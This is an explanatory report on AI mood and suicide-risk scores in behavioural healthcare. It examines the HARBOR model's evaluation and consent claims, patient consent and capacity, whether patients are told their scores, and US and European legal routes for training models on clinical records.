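# AI mood and risk scores in behavioural healthcare: consent, anonymisation and decision-support status

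## How mood and risk scores are made and used

Behavioural healthcare is care for mental illness and substance use disorders. Its clinicians have few laboratory tests and rely mainly on conversation, observation and questionnaires. Hospitals, researchers and companies now also use software that turns data about a patient into a number. A mood score places a person's current or future mood on a scale, for example from severe depression to mania, the abnormally raised mood and energy seen in bipolar disorder. A risk score estimates the chance of a harmful event, such as a suicide attempt, within a stated period.

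Much of the interest comes from suicide prevention. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that 50% to 80% of people who die by suicide had contact with the health system in the year before their death, and that clinicians are generally poor at predicting which patients will attempt suicide. If a patient's records already contain warning signs, a computer might detect them sooner.

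### From a patient's data to a clinician's alert

Developers first have to decide what the score should predict, which is harder than it sounds. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, followed a team at GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands, as it built a score for the risk of a suicide incident within one month. The team had the records of 5,044 patients and two internal counts of suicide incidents. The counts differed, partly because the medical director's office recorded only severe cases. The team included every incident, severe or not, but clinicians still thought the totals were too low. A computer search of the daily notes for missed incidents returned mostly irrelevant results, because a note that a patient was "not feeling suicidal" contains the same words as a note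 raising alarm.

The next step is to choose the features, the variables that the model takes as input. Some, such as a previous attempt or substance dependence, come straight from the record. Others have to be approximated. The Dutch team estimated a patient's social network from the contacts listed in the file, and the quality of the therapeutic relationship from the number of main practitioners the patient had during a hospital stay. The developers knew these were rough substitutes. Clinicians had hoped to use the institution's own suicide questionnaire, but only 21.95% of cases had a recent one. Staff also seemed to fill it in mostly when they were already worried, so a model trained on it would have learned partly from their suspicions.

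Developers then fit a model to past cases whose outcome they know. A well-known example is the work of Simon and colleagues, which *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes. Their data covered almost 20 million visits by 2.96 million patients in seven health systems, with features that reached back as far as five years before each visit. They used logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

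p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is a feature, such as age or the number of past attempts, and each b is its weight. Training finds the weights that best fit past patients' outcomes. Simon and colleagues added a lasso penalty, which removes unhelpful features by pushing their weights to zero.

A fair test needs patients whom the developers kept out of training. Peña-Gómez and colleagues linked hospital records, a regional suicide-risk register, forensic records of suicide deaths and pharmacy data for mental health patients in Sabadell, Catalonia. They trained on 80% of 32,661 patients and tested on the rest. Their best model found 86% of the test patients with suicidal behaviour, and 58% of the patients it flagged had it. The model flagged about 826 people, about 475 of them correctly. The team counted any recorded attempt or suicide death during a study period of more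 than six years, which made the outcome fairly common, at 8.5% of patients. Simon and colleagues looked at only the 90 days after a visit and found roughly one attempt for every 830 visits. When the outcome is that rare, most of the people a model flags will not go on to make an attempt. The Catalan team also removed patients without suicidal behaviour from its training data until there were only two for each patient with it. This helps a model learn the rarer group, but unless developers correct for it afterwards, the predicted probabilities will be too high, even if the model ranks patients well.

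Finally, the score has to reach someone. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) scored 77,973 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for their risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. This happened during ordinary care and required no interview or extra data collection, so patients could be scored without doing anything or knowing about it. REACH VET, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also works from records. At GGzE, clinicians rejected a proposal to use the score to choose which patients should get the suicide questionnaire. They accepted a milder version, in which a decline in the emotional tone of the daily notes prompts staff to give the questionnaire if there is no recent one. GGzE is not yet using its score.

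Some companies use what patients write to alert care staff to possible problems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action*, the therapy company Talkspace scans patients' messages for signs of suicide risk and alerts the therapist, and had flagged 32,000 members by late 2023. NeuroFlow, a maker of behavioural health software, alerts a care manager when a patient's journal entry raises concern. Developers usually describe products like these as decision-support tools, meaning software that informs clinicians but leaves decisions to them.

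### Questionnaires, phones and voices

Scores from clinical records usually predict suicide attempts or deaths, because health systems record those events. Scores from questionnaires, phones, wearables or voice recordings usually estimate mood, and the models that produce them are typically trained to match a separate questionnaire or a clinician's rating.

The PHQ-9 is one of two short questionnaires that appear throughout this field. It lists the nine symptoms psychiatrists use to define major depression. The patient marks how often each was a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), which gives a total between 0 and 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The ninth item concerns thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) checked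 the totals of 580 patients against interviews by mental health professionals. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. Only 31% of the patients who scored 9 or more had major depression. Kroenke and colleagues expected the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before making a diagnosis.

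The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety, with seven items, the same two-week window and a total from 0 to 21. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) tested it on 965 primary care patients in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*. A cut-off of 10 correctly identified 89% of patients with generalised anxiety disorder and 82% of those without it, but only 29% of patients who scored 10 or more had the disorder. Both questionnaires work well for initial screening and for gauging severity, but neither measures mania.

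Between questionnaires, phones and wearables can collect data without any action by the user, which is called passive sensing. *OAK-Mind* (2026) infers changes in depression and anxiety from sleep, physical activity, movement between places and phone use. It uses two public datasets, GLOBEM, with 497 participants, and the College Experience Study, which followed 215 students over four years. In both, the prediction target is the participant's own response to the PHQ-4, a four-item questionnaire. *TimeSRL* (2026) pairs each weekly response in the same datasets with the preceding 14 days of behaviour, and describes generalising from one group of people to another as a persistent open challenge.

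Some systems also use a person's voice to score mood or risk. *DepressionAgent* (2026) assesses depression risk from pauses, speech rate and variation in pitch, along with facial expression and posture. *Identifying Mood Episodes Using Dialogue Features from Clinical Interviews* (2019) uses data from the PRIORI project, in which people with bipolar disorder used a study phone with recording software as their main phone for up to 13 months. A clinician called them once a week and rated their depression and mania on separate scales. The final dataset had 641 calls from 47 people, and only 56 of the calls came from manic periods.

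### Treating a patient and training a model

A therapist who uses a patient's PHQ-9 answers to plan the next month of treatment is using them for the purpose the patient had in mind. If a developer trains a model on those answers or other treatment records, that is secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one for which the data were collected. Any benefit from the training goes mostly to other people later on. The same PHQ-9 total can be used for either purpose, so the purpose cannot be identified from the score alone.

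The ethics committee for the Catalan study waived consent on the grounds that the team used existing data that an independent agency had fully anonymised. Talkspace, by contrast, trained its algorithm on therapy transcripts with clients' consent, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### HARBOR and its three patients

HARBOR is a small system that raises nearly all of these issues. *HARBOR* (Siddhant, 2025) presents it as a language model for behavioural healthcare, meaning the kind of model behind chatbots, further trained for one job. Siddhant works at the company MainCharacter.AI and describes the work as a position paper and a proof of concept.

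The data come from PEARL, a dataset of three adult patients with one observation a month for four years: 48 months each, 144 in all. This makes PEARL a longitudinal record, a series of linked observations of the same people over time. Each monthly entry holds:

- sleep duration, step count, and calories eaten and burned
- blood glucose, vitamin D, cholesterol and thyroid-stimulating hormone
- weight and body fat percentage
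- the number of photos the person took
- location entropy, a measure of how widely a person's time is spread over different places
- monthly spending relative to income
- PHQ-9 and GAD-7 totals

Each month is also labelled with the score that the model should produce, which Siddhant calls the Harbor Risk Score. It runs from −3 (severe depression with inability to function or work) through 0 (stable mood) to +3 (severe mania with the same inability). The patients rated themselves, and a licensed provider then validated the ratings.

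Siddhant started from an open-source language model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Siddhant first continued the model's training on psychiatry, psychology and therapy textbooks and other non-fiction about behavioural health. Siddhant then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on question-and-answer pairs that Siddhant had generated from textbooks and clinical guidelines. Next came reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement with expert reasoning and penalised extreme or inconsistent scores. Siddhant also had the model write out its reasoning about tables of values and refine it over repeated rounds. The paper does not make clear which of these stages used the patients' months of data.

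In the main test, Siddhant split the 144 months at random into 48 for training, 48 for validation (the tuning of settings) and 48 for the final test. HARBOR gave the exact score in 69% of the test months, against 54% for logistic regression. The best general-purpose language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, managed 29%. Accuracy fell when Siddhant divided the data by time or by patient:

| Model | Random split | Split by time | Split by patient |
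|---|---|---|---|
| HARBOR | 69% | 60% | 56% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Random forest | 54% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 27% | 25% |

The random split flatters every model that learned from PEARL. A person's weight, cholesterol and spending habits change slowly, so one month looks much like the next, and mood often carries over too. When months go into the three piles at random, more than half of the test months have the month just before or just after them in the training pile. A model can then do well by recognising whose month it is and recalling how that person was doing at about that time. It has no such help with a new patient, which is the situation in a clinic, so 56% is the more relevant figure. (Some of the drop may come from harder test months, since Gemini 3 Pro, which had no training on PEARL, also lost four points.)

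HARBOR and logistic regression both lose 13 percentage points when tested on new people. Siddhant reads the table as a sign that HARBOR holds up better than the other models, but this is true only when the loss is measured as a proportion of each model's starting score. HARBOR leads logistic regression by 15 points under all three splits, but with 48 test months, that lead amounts to about seven months. If the months were independent, the 95% interval around HARBOR's main result would run from roughly 55% to 80%, but they come from the same three people and are far from independent. Siddhant accepts that PEARL cannot support claims about patients in general.

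The comparison with Gemini and its rivals is even weaker. In the main test, these models had to score months on a seven-point scale without any examples of how these three people use it. GPT-5.2 gave the exact score in only 23% of months, but its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the true ones, so it put the months in roughly the right order.

It is also hard to tell how much the phone, laboratory and spending data add. The inputs include two self-report questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and the model predicts a self-rating of mood. A model could predict that rating fairly well from the questionnaires alone, at least on the depressed side of the scale. Siddhant varied five things in follow-up tests, including how far ahead the model had to predict (accuracy fell to 52% at three months), but did not report a run without the questionnaires.

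Despite its name, the Harbor Risk Score rates mood, not the risk of a specific event. Siddhant reports no suicide attempts, hospital admissions or deaths among the outcomes, so the model could not learn what precedes them. The provider's validation makes the mood ratings more trustworthy, but it does not turn them into measures of risk. A higher score does not mean more danger, because both ends of the scale describe severe illness. A single scale also cannot represent a mixed state, in which someone has depressive and manic symptoms at once, whereas the two scales in PRIORI could record both.

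What people say about how they feel does not always match what they later do. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* cites earlier research in which between a third and a half of patients had denied suicidal thoughts before their attempt. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* found that, among adolescents who attempted suicide within a year of filling in a teenage version of the PHQ-9, 67.9% had not reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9. Even so, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* followed 1,818 emergency department patients and found that a brief self-report scale significantly improved the prediction of attempts over the next one and six months. That study checked patients' answers against attempts, whereas NeuroFlow's study of more than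 30,000 app users, reported in Pennic's (2025) *AI Shows High Accuracy in Suicide Risk Assessment*, found that daily mood ratings predicted suicidal thoughts, which are closer to harm than mood is but are still not attempts.

Siddhant covers patients' rights in a few lines, stating that all data "was collected with informed consent and anonymized prior to use" and that HARBOR is "intended exclusively as a clinical decision-support tool". Larger projects give much the same assurances, and each assurance leaves a question open. The first is what patients must agree to before their data train a model, and when the law accepts something else in place of their agreement. The second is whether four years of one person's weight, blood tests, movements and spending can ever count as anonymous, especially when the developer plans to release the dataset, as Siddhant does. The third is who checks that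 a product labelled "decision support", which can help take software outside the US definition of a medical device, works before a clinician relies on it.

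## What valid consent requires at collection, training and scoring

Siddhant's assurance of informed consent covers only the collection of the PEARL data. Patients in a project like this must also decide whether a developer may train a model on their data and whether software may score them. A patient might refuse the training and still want a score that could help with their own treatment.

Researchers often seek consent for only one of collection, training and scoring. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (2026) describes a Spanish project whose researchers will seek consent from the people they interview about the software. They have a waiver of consent for the health records used to train the model, because asking every patient would make the research impossible.

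### Five conditions

Consent is valid when a person has the relevant information, understands it, voluntarily agrees to something specific, and can later change their mind. The practical requirements depend on which decision the person is making.

At collection, people need to know what will be recorded, how often, and who will see it. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), eight clinicians tried AI note-taking software with actors playing patients, and only two asked permission to record, though they might have been more careful with real patients. Before training, people also need to know who is building the model, whether that organisation plans to sell it, and who else will receive the data. For scoring, *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* argues that health systems must tell patients that the software can be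 wrong, monitors sensitive material such as psychiatry notes, may recommend steps that are not obvious, and may prompt an intervention without a clinician initiating it.

Giving people information does not guarantee that they understand it. For this reason, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, gave young people and caregivers a four-question comprehension test before accepting their consent to the study. Model training is especially hard to explain. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) surveyed 21 members of hospital patient councils, 17 of whom had a university degree. On average, they rated the statement that they understood how developers build AI models at 2.71 on a five-point scale.

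Money is one source of pressure that can make consent less than voluntary. *Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses data from 623 patients with suicidal thoughts or recent suicidal behaviour, who received $10 for a first assessment and $1 for each phone survey. With six surveys a day for three months, a patient who answered everything could earn about $550. Paying people for their time is fair, but payment per survey also gives someone in crisis a reason to continue when they would rather stop. Dependence on a clinician is another source of pressure, and it is harder to see. A patient may fear that refusing will damage the relationship or affect their care. If the provider who validated PEARL's mood ratings was also treating the patients, someone else should have asked for their consent.

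Specific consent matters because people are more comfortable sharing some kinds of data than others. Zhang, Eisner and colleagues (2026), in *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, surveyed 309 people with psychosis in the United Kingdom. About 43% were comfortable with university researchers using passive sensing to learn about their feelings, behaviour, health or whereabouts, and 24% were uncomfortable. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Only four of 20 kinds of data had majority support: heart rate, sleep, mood and fears of getting worse. Respondents were least comfortable sharing personal information, such as location. PEARL includes photo counts, spending and a measure of location. A patient could reasonably agree to sleep tracking but refuse all three.

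Withdrawal is simplest at collection, where a participant can take off the wearable or delete the app. A hospital can also stop scoring someone who objects. Withdrawal is harder after training, because deleting a patient's record does not remove what a model has learned from it. Researchers can also treat a refusal to answer as data. In the suicide-risk dataset above, patients declined to answer the questions about suicidal thoughts in 3,059 surveys. The researchers kept those surveys, reasoning that a refusal may itself be a sign of risk. This is statistically sound, but a patient who skips a question probably assumes they have told the researchers nothing.

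### Three legal forms of consent

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires explicit consent when an organisation relies on consent to use health data. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, the version of consent is a signed permission called an authorisation. The Common Rule, which governs research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, requires informed consent.

| | GDPR explicit consent | HIPAA authorisation | Common Rule informed consent |
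|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Who controls the data, each purpose, and the right to withdraw | Which information, who may release it, who may receive it, each purpose, and an expiry date or event | Purpose, procedures, duration, risks, benefits, alternatives and confidentiality |
| Understanding | Clear and plain language | Plain language | Understandable language, opening with a short summary of the key facts |
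| Voluntariness | The person can refuse without suffering for it; a clear imbalance of power casts doubt on consent | A provider generally cannot make treatment depend on a signature, except for treatment that is part of research | Researchers must minimise coercion and undue influence, and add safeguards for people with impaired decision-making capacity |
| Specificity | Separate consent for separate purposes, with some leeway for research | A specific description of the information and purpose; a therapist's separately kept session notes need their own authorisation | A description of the particular study, or broad consent to future research |
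| Withdrawal | At any time, and as easily as the person agreed; earlier use remains lawful | In writing; it does not undo what others have already done in reliance on the authorisation | The person can stop taking part at any time without penalty |

Explicit consent under the GDPR requires a clear statement of agreement, so continuing to use an app is not enough. The organisation must also be able to prove that the person consented. A HIPAA authorisation gives permission to release records. It must identify the recipient and the purpose, but HIPAA does not require it to explain the risks of a study. Common Rule consent must explain those risks, and a US study that uses hospital records may need both. All three laws also allow some uses of data without consent.

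Scoring in ordinary care often requires none of the three forms of consent. HIPAA lets providers use records for treatment without an authorisation, the Common Rule covers research and not routine care, and the GDPR gives health services legal grounds other than consent for using patient data, though they must still tell patients what they use it for. Whether a hospital asks patients before scoring them therefore depends mostly on ethics and local policy.

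The boundary between care and research also blurs when a hospital uses new patients' data to keep improving its model. Faith Wershba's Hastings Center essay *Ethical Considerations for Using AI to Predict Suicide Risk* treats this as quality improvement that needs no consent if only that hospital uses the model. Wershba is less sure about a model meant for other health systems. The distinction is a little too convenient for developers, since a hospital can improve a model for its own use and later license it to others.

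### When a person's capacity changes

Valid consent requires decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Assessors usually look at whether a person can understand the facts, appreciate what they mean for themselves, reason about the options and express a choice. The MacCAT-CR, a structured interview for research consent, gives up to 26 points for understanding, 6 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no settled pass mark, and courts and clinicians still have to decide from scores like these whether a person has capacity.

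A psychiatric diagnosis does not establish whether a patient can consent. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) covers an analysis of 58 studies in which 45% of patients in psychiatric settings lacked the capacity to consent to treatment or admission, compared with 34% in general medical settings. The difference was not statistically significant. Calcedo-Barba and colleagues conclude that most people with severe mental illness can make rational decisions about their care, and that impairments are often temporary and respond to simpler information and training.

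A person can also have capacity for one decision and lack it for another on the same day. Morena, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, cite research on acutely ill people with schizophrenia in which about half could consent to taking part in research, but only about a third could consent to treatment. This is another reason to keep consent for collection, training and scoring separate.

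Much less research covers bipolar disorder, the condition that a scale like HARBOR's suits best. Morena and colleagues describe a study in which inpatients with mania, or its milder form hypomania, did worse than outpatients on understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice. Findings on depression conflict. In *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) found only 17 relevant publications and described the effect of depression on capacity as uncertain. A standard test might also miss impaired capacity, since a severely depressed person can fully understand a consent form and not care what happens to them.

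Passive sensing continues during mood episodes. *When to Intervene* (2019) describes how the PRIORI project's app recorded participants' side of every call on their study phones. By then it had collected 51,970 calls, almost 4,000 hours of speech, from 51 people with bipolar disorder and nine healthy volunteers. A participant who signed up while well would still be recorded during a manic episode, perhaps saying things they would later regret. The researchers could not simply pause the app at those times, because they wanted to study changes in mood.

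PEARL raises the same problem. If any of the three patients spent months at either end of the scale, too ill to function or work, their data were collected while they may have been unable to consent.

Detention in hospital puts pressure on patients whose capacity to consent may already be in doubt. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* reports that patients treated voluntarily had considerably better capacity scores than those treated involuntarily. Detained patients also depend on staff who help decide when they can leave, and may agree to monitoring to seem cooperative.

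Patients do not agree to everything, however. In *A Survey of Preferences for Sensing Technologies*, Barrera, Ghenciulescu and colleagues (2025) questioned 83 acutely ill inpatients in Oxford, most of them detained and most with clinical levels of persecutory delusions. Of these patients, 54% would allow a wearable sensor to monitor them around the clock, 61% would let someone send their data away for analysis or storage, and 72% wanted the device to rate how severe their condition was. In an older survey of people with physical illnesses such as arthritis, the corresponding figures were 72%, 83% and 84%. The Oxford figures probably overstate support among all such inpatients, because the study excluded people who lacked capacity and 31 others declined to take part. The questions were also about hypothetical devices, and agreeing in a survey is much easier than wearing a sensor for months.

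Excluding everyone whose capacity is in doubt would avoid these problems but leave gaps in the training data. The 623-patient suicide-risk study excluded people who could not consent and people with severe cognitive impairment, including from psychosis or acute intoxication, so a model trained on its data has learned little about some of the patients clinicians worry about most.

### Renewing consent and planning ahead

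One response is to ask for consent again. Morena and colleagues say that clinicians should reassess capacity repeatedly when a procedure needs consent over a long period. Projects with regular contact could do this with little extra effort. In PRIORI, the clinician on the weekly call could also have asked whether participants still wanted to take part. Some researchers propose dynamic consent, in which participants manage their choices through a website or app. But asking again works badly during an episode, when agreement may not be valid and refusal may reflect the illness. It helps more after recovery, when the person can decide whether researchers may keep the data recorded during the episode.

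People can also use a psychiatric advance directive to set out, while well, how they want to be treated in a future crisis. Clinicians can check a person's capacity to write one with the CAT-PAD, an 18-item assessment of understanding, appreciation and reasoning. A similar document for sensing could specify whether the phone should keep recording during an episode, whom the researchers should contact, and what should happen if the person objects at the time.

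That last point is the difficult one because the earlier instruction and the present objection come from the same person. With treatment, the usual argument for following the earlier instruction is that it protects the patient. That argument is much weaker for training data, which mainly benefits other people, so an objection should stop collection even if the person has lost capacity. Safety monitoring is closer to treatment. In the 623-patient study, a clinical team watched survey responses as they arrived and intervened when someone reported high suicidal intent. A patient might sensibly ask in advance for such monitoring to continue even if they later object. Consent forms should treat training-data collection and safety monitoring separately, even when the same app does both.

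### Whether to tell patients about their scores

REACH VET, the Veterans Affairs programme, gives clinicians a monthly list of patients whom its model rates as high risk. In an early account from one large facility, clinicians considered extra services for all 313 veterans on the list and contacted 207, but recorded telling only 22 of the 313 (7%) that they were at high statistical risk. Some clinicians may have told patients without recording it. Others may not have known how to explain the result, or may have thought that telling patients would do harm. The programme later produced sample scripts and training videos. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* reports that by October 2020 providers nationally had contacted 98% of the veterans identified, but a clinician can contact a patient without mentioning the score.

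Two other health systems chose not to tell patients about a suicide risk model they were piloting. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 62 patients at these two systems and a third. At one pilot site, a flag prompted clinicians to assess the 5% of patients with the highest scores. At the other, case managers phoned the top 2.5%. Most of those interviewed did not know that the model had flagged them.

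*A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models*, by Yarborough and Stumbo, is the fullest attempt to work out what patients are owed. It draws on focus groups with 23 patients and family members, a survey with 1,357 respondents, and interviews with patients, clinicians, administrators, model developers and a bioethicist. Under autonomy, the framework includes a right to informed consent and a choice to conceal or reveal one's risk. Survey respondents supported the use of their data for suicide risk prediction in principle, but wanted only trusted clinicians to see the results, and worried about anxiety, stigma and strain on their relationship with the clinician.

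Patients' and clinicians' interests conflict most directly over whether patients can conceal their risk. A patient can normally keep suicidal thoughts private by denying them when asked, but a score based on records removes much of that control. At the first pilot site, staff encouraged clinicians to give flagged patients a full suicide assessment even if they had denied suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. Much of the software's value to clinicians is that it can flag such patients, since many people deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* found that 73% of 40 administrators and clinicians at the same three systems thought health systems had a responsibility to use records to monitor suicide risk. But 13 of the 62 patients interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues feared that a flag could lead to coercive or inappropriate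 treatment or legal consequences, and some had already been through involuntary admission or a police welfare check.

The Hastings Center essay distinguishes between telling patients that software screens their records and telling them the result. Wershba compares undisclosed screening to a laboratory running a genetic test for breast cancer risk on blood drawn for a routine test. A patient who learns the result has to absorb both the bad news and the fact that nobody asked for their consent. Some people might accept screening but not want to know the outcome, and others might not want anyone to make the prediction at all.

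Disclosure also lets patients correct the score by supplying facts it missed. Patients interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues pointed out that records often lack important facts, such as a family history of suicide, access to firearms or what it is like to live with chronic pain. However, the score may be getting harder to explain. The original REACH VET model used 61 variables, while *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a new version with 650.

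Distress is the most obvious reason for not telling people. Thirteen of the 62 patients worried that contacting people about their risk could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts, and almost none of the thirteen were among those who feared coercion. Yarborough and colleagues reply that, according to a review of the research, asking about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. That is reassuring about the conversation, but hearing that a computer has placed you in the top 5% for risk is different from being asked about suicide. The pilots cannot show whether this news causes distress, because nobody told the patients about the model.

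The closest evidence comes from an anonymous survey of 102 veterans in a psychiatric unit, who read three scripts for explaining a REACH VET flag. Asked to imagine the conversation they liked best, 78% disagreed that it would leave them feeling hopeless, and seven people agreed. One script stressed that most people the model identifies will not be at risk. Some veterans found it gentler, but respondents said they understood the programme better from a script that listed their risk factors and asked for their ideas. These results favour careful disclosure, but respondents only imagined the phone call, and only about half of those who received the survey returned it.

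Either policy can lead to stigma and avoidance of care. One patient in the Yarborough interviews, who had tried to buy life insurance, feared that companies would use scores to deny people services. A young person in the study by Dayal and colleagues said they would feel unheard if a doctor spent an appointment for a twisted ankle asking about depression. Secrecy can also drive people away. In *I Don't Trust AI* (2026), a study of college-aged counselling clients, one participant would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around their sessions, so hiding its use would keep such a client only until they found out.

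Recent studies suggest that patients agree more on being told about AI use than on being able to opt out. On average, the 21 patient council members rated the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used 4.48 out of 5, but rated the need for an opt-out only 3.33. The nine young patients and one caregiver whom Dayal and colleagues interviewed wanted explicit consent. Both groups were small, and the first was 95% white and highly educated. *Attitudes towards Risk Prediction in a Help Seeking Population* found that, among people seeking help at early detection centres for mental disorders, 49% favoured having their risk predicted and 35% would refuse. One respondent said that knowing "would drive me crazy".

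Together, these findings support telling every patient about the software before it flags anyone, and letting them opt out. Requiring patients to opt in would respect their choices more fully, but would miss those at risk who never got round to it. There is less evidence on revealing individual results, so a clinician should first ask whether the patient wants to know. Patients strongly preferred to have these conversations with a mental health professional they already knew. Of the 45 clinicians surveyed by Dayal and colleagues, 18 would raise a patient's risk status at the next visit, when the conversation could be with a professional the patient knows.

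### What PEARL's consent statement would have to document

*GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) includes the consent form, the ethics board's approval letter, the payment terms and the instructions that participants received. Siddhant provides none of these and does not name an ethics board.

The dates raise a further question. PEARL covers 48 months and the paper appeared in December 2025, so collection must have begun by about the start of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Consent from that time is unlikely to have mentioned training a large language model. Either the patients agreed to this later, or their original consent was very broad. To show that the consent was valid, Siddhant would have to document:

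- who asked the patients for consent, when, and whether that person was also treating them
- which legal form the consent took, and which ethics board reviewed the project (or why none had to)
- whether each patient agreed separately to the collection of location, photo counts, spending and blood tests
- whether they agreed to let a company train a language model on their data, and to any commercial use
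- whether they agreed to the public release of four years of monthly records, and what they knew about the risk that someone could recognise them
- how anyone checked their capacity, and what happened to collection during severe depression or mania
- what payment or free care they received, and what would have happened if they had refused
- how they could withdraw, and what would then happen to released copies of the data and to the trained model
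- whether HARBOR's scores ever reached the patients or their clinicians, and whether the patients had agreed to that

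## Training models on clinical records without asking each patient

Siddhant had three patients to ask, but Simon and colleagues would have had to reach 2.96 million people for their suicide-risk model, some of whom had died. At that scale, developers look for a lawful way to use the records without each patient's agreement. US hospitals have four main routes under HIPAA, though tighter rules apply to some therapy notes and addiction records. European hospitals need two separate justifications for any use of health data.

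### Four routes under HIPAA

HIPAA binds most healthcare providers and insurers, along with their business associates, the companies that handle patient records for them. A hospital's easiest route to training data is healthcare operations, HIPAA's term for running and improving a health service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) includes quality improvement in this category, provided that obtaining generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. A hospital that trains a score to decide which of its own patients to phone can usually rely on this route. It then needs neither ethics board approval nor patients' signatures, but it must use only the minimum data necessary for the task. That limit is hard to apply to a model like the new version of REACH VET, which has 650 variables, because developers often learn which variables matter only by training on them.

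A vendor can do this training on the hospital's behalf. It can also pool the records of several client hospitals to analyse those hospitals' operations. It generally cannot use identifiable records to build its own product, because its contract can permit only what HIPAA would allow the hospital to do.

If the main aim is generalisable knowledge, the work is research, and the hospital needs either signed authorisations or a waiver. An ethics board can grant the waiver, as can a privacy board, which reviews only the privacy questions. The board must find that:

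- the study poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy, with adequate plans to protect identifiers, destroy them as early as possible and prevent other uses
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without identifiable records.

The Common Rule has a similar waiver test, but it exempts much research on records that HIPAA already protects. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts how intensive-care patients will fare. The ethics board at the hospital group Mass General Brigham waived consent for the study, and the researchers cannot share the hospital's data. A board like this weighs risk and practicality, but it does not have to find that patients would have agreed.

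A hospital can share records with outsiders as a limited data set, which omits names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers but can keep dates, towns and postcodes. Developers need the dates to train a model that predicts, for example, who will attempt suicide within 30 days of a visit. The rules, reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, allow limited data sets only for research, public health or healthcare operations. The recipient must sign a data-use agreement that states who may use the data and for what, and must promise not to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA does not require an ethics board to approve the release, so patients depend mainly on a contract between two organisations for protection.

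Vendors have the most freedom with de-identified data, which meet HIPAA's standard for removing identity. De-identifying a record is itself a use of it, so a vendor may do it only if its contract with the hospital says so. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains this in *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*, written for organisations that exchange records between providers. Once the data are de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies, and the vendor can train a commercial model on them unless another law prevents it. HHS has also insisted, in commentary that Morgan Lewis (2014) quotes, that such contracts explicitly identify what the vendor may do with patients' information.

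One clause in a software contract can therefore let a company train models on years of therapy records. HIPAA restricts the sale of identifiable records, including limited data sets, but not the sale of de-identified ones, so a hospital could agree to the clause in return for a lower price on the software. Patients do not see these contracts, and none of the four routes requires the hospital to tell a patient that their record was used to train a model.

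### Therapy notes and addiction records

HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes much stronger protection, but defines them narrowly. They are a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in a counselling session, and they must be kept separate from the rest of the record. HHS reasoned, as Bricker Graydon also reports, that these are the therapist's personal notes and of little or no use to anyone else. Nearly every use beyond the therapist's own needs the patient's authorisation, and the research waiver does not apply. HIPAA lets a hospital use the notes in its own training programmes, but only those in which students and trainees learn counselling under supervision. On a plain reading, a vendor would need authorisation even to de-identify the notes.

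This keeps less information out of a scoring model than patients might expect. Diagnoses, symptoms, treatment plans, medication and test results fall outside the definition, so PHQ-9 totals get no extra protection. Neither do the daily notes that most hospital staff write in the main record, like those the Dutch team searched for missed suicide incidents. The compliance company D3Rx's *Psychotherapy Notes* states that most behavioural health practices put their session notes in the main record too, though it gives no figures. Where that happens, a detailed account of someone's therapy can enter training data by the same routes as a blood test result. State law is sometimes stricter.

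Addiction treatment records have their own federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, which cover programmes that receive federal assistance and diagnose, treat or refer people with substance use disorders. The rules date from the 1970s, when Congress feared that people would avoid treatment if the police could use their records against them. HHS amended the rules in 2024 and gave organisations until 16 February 2026 to comply.

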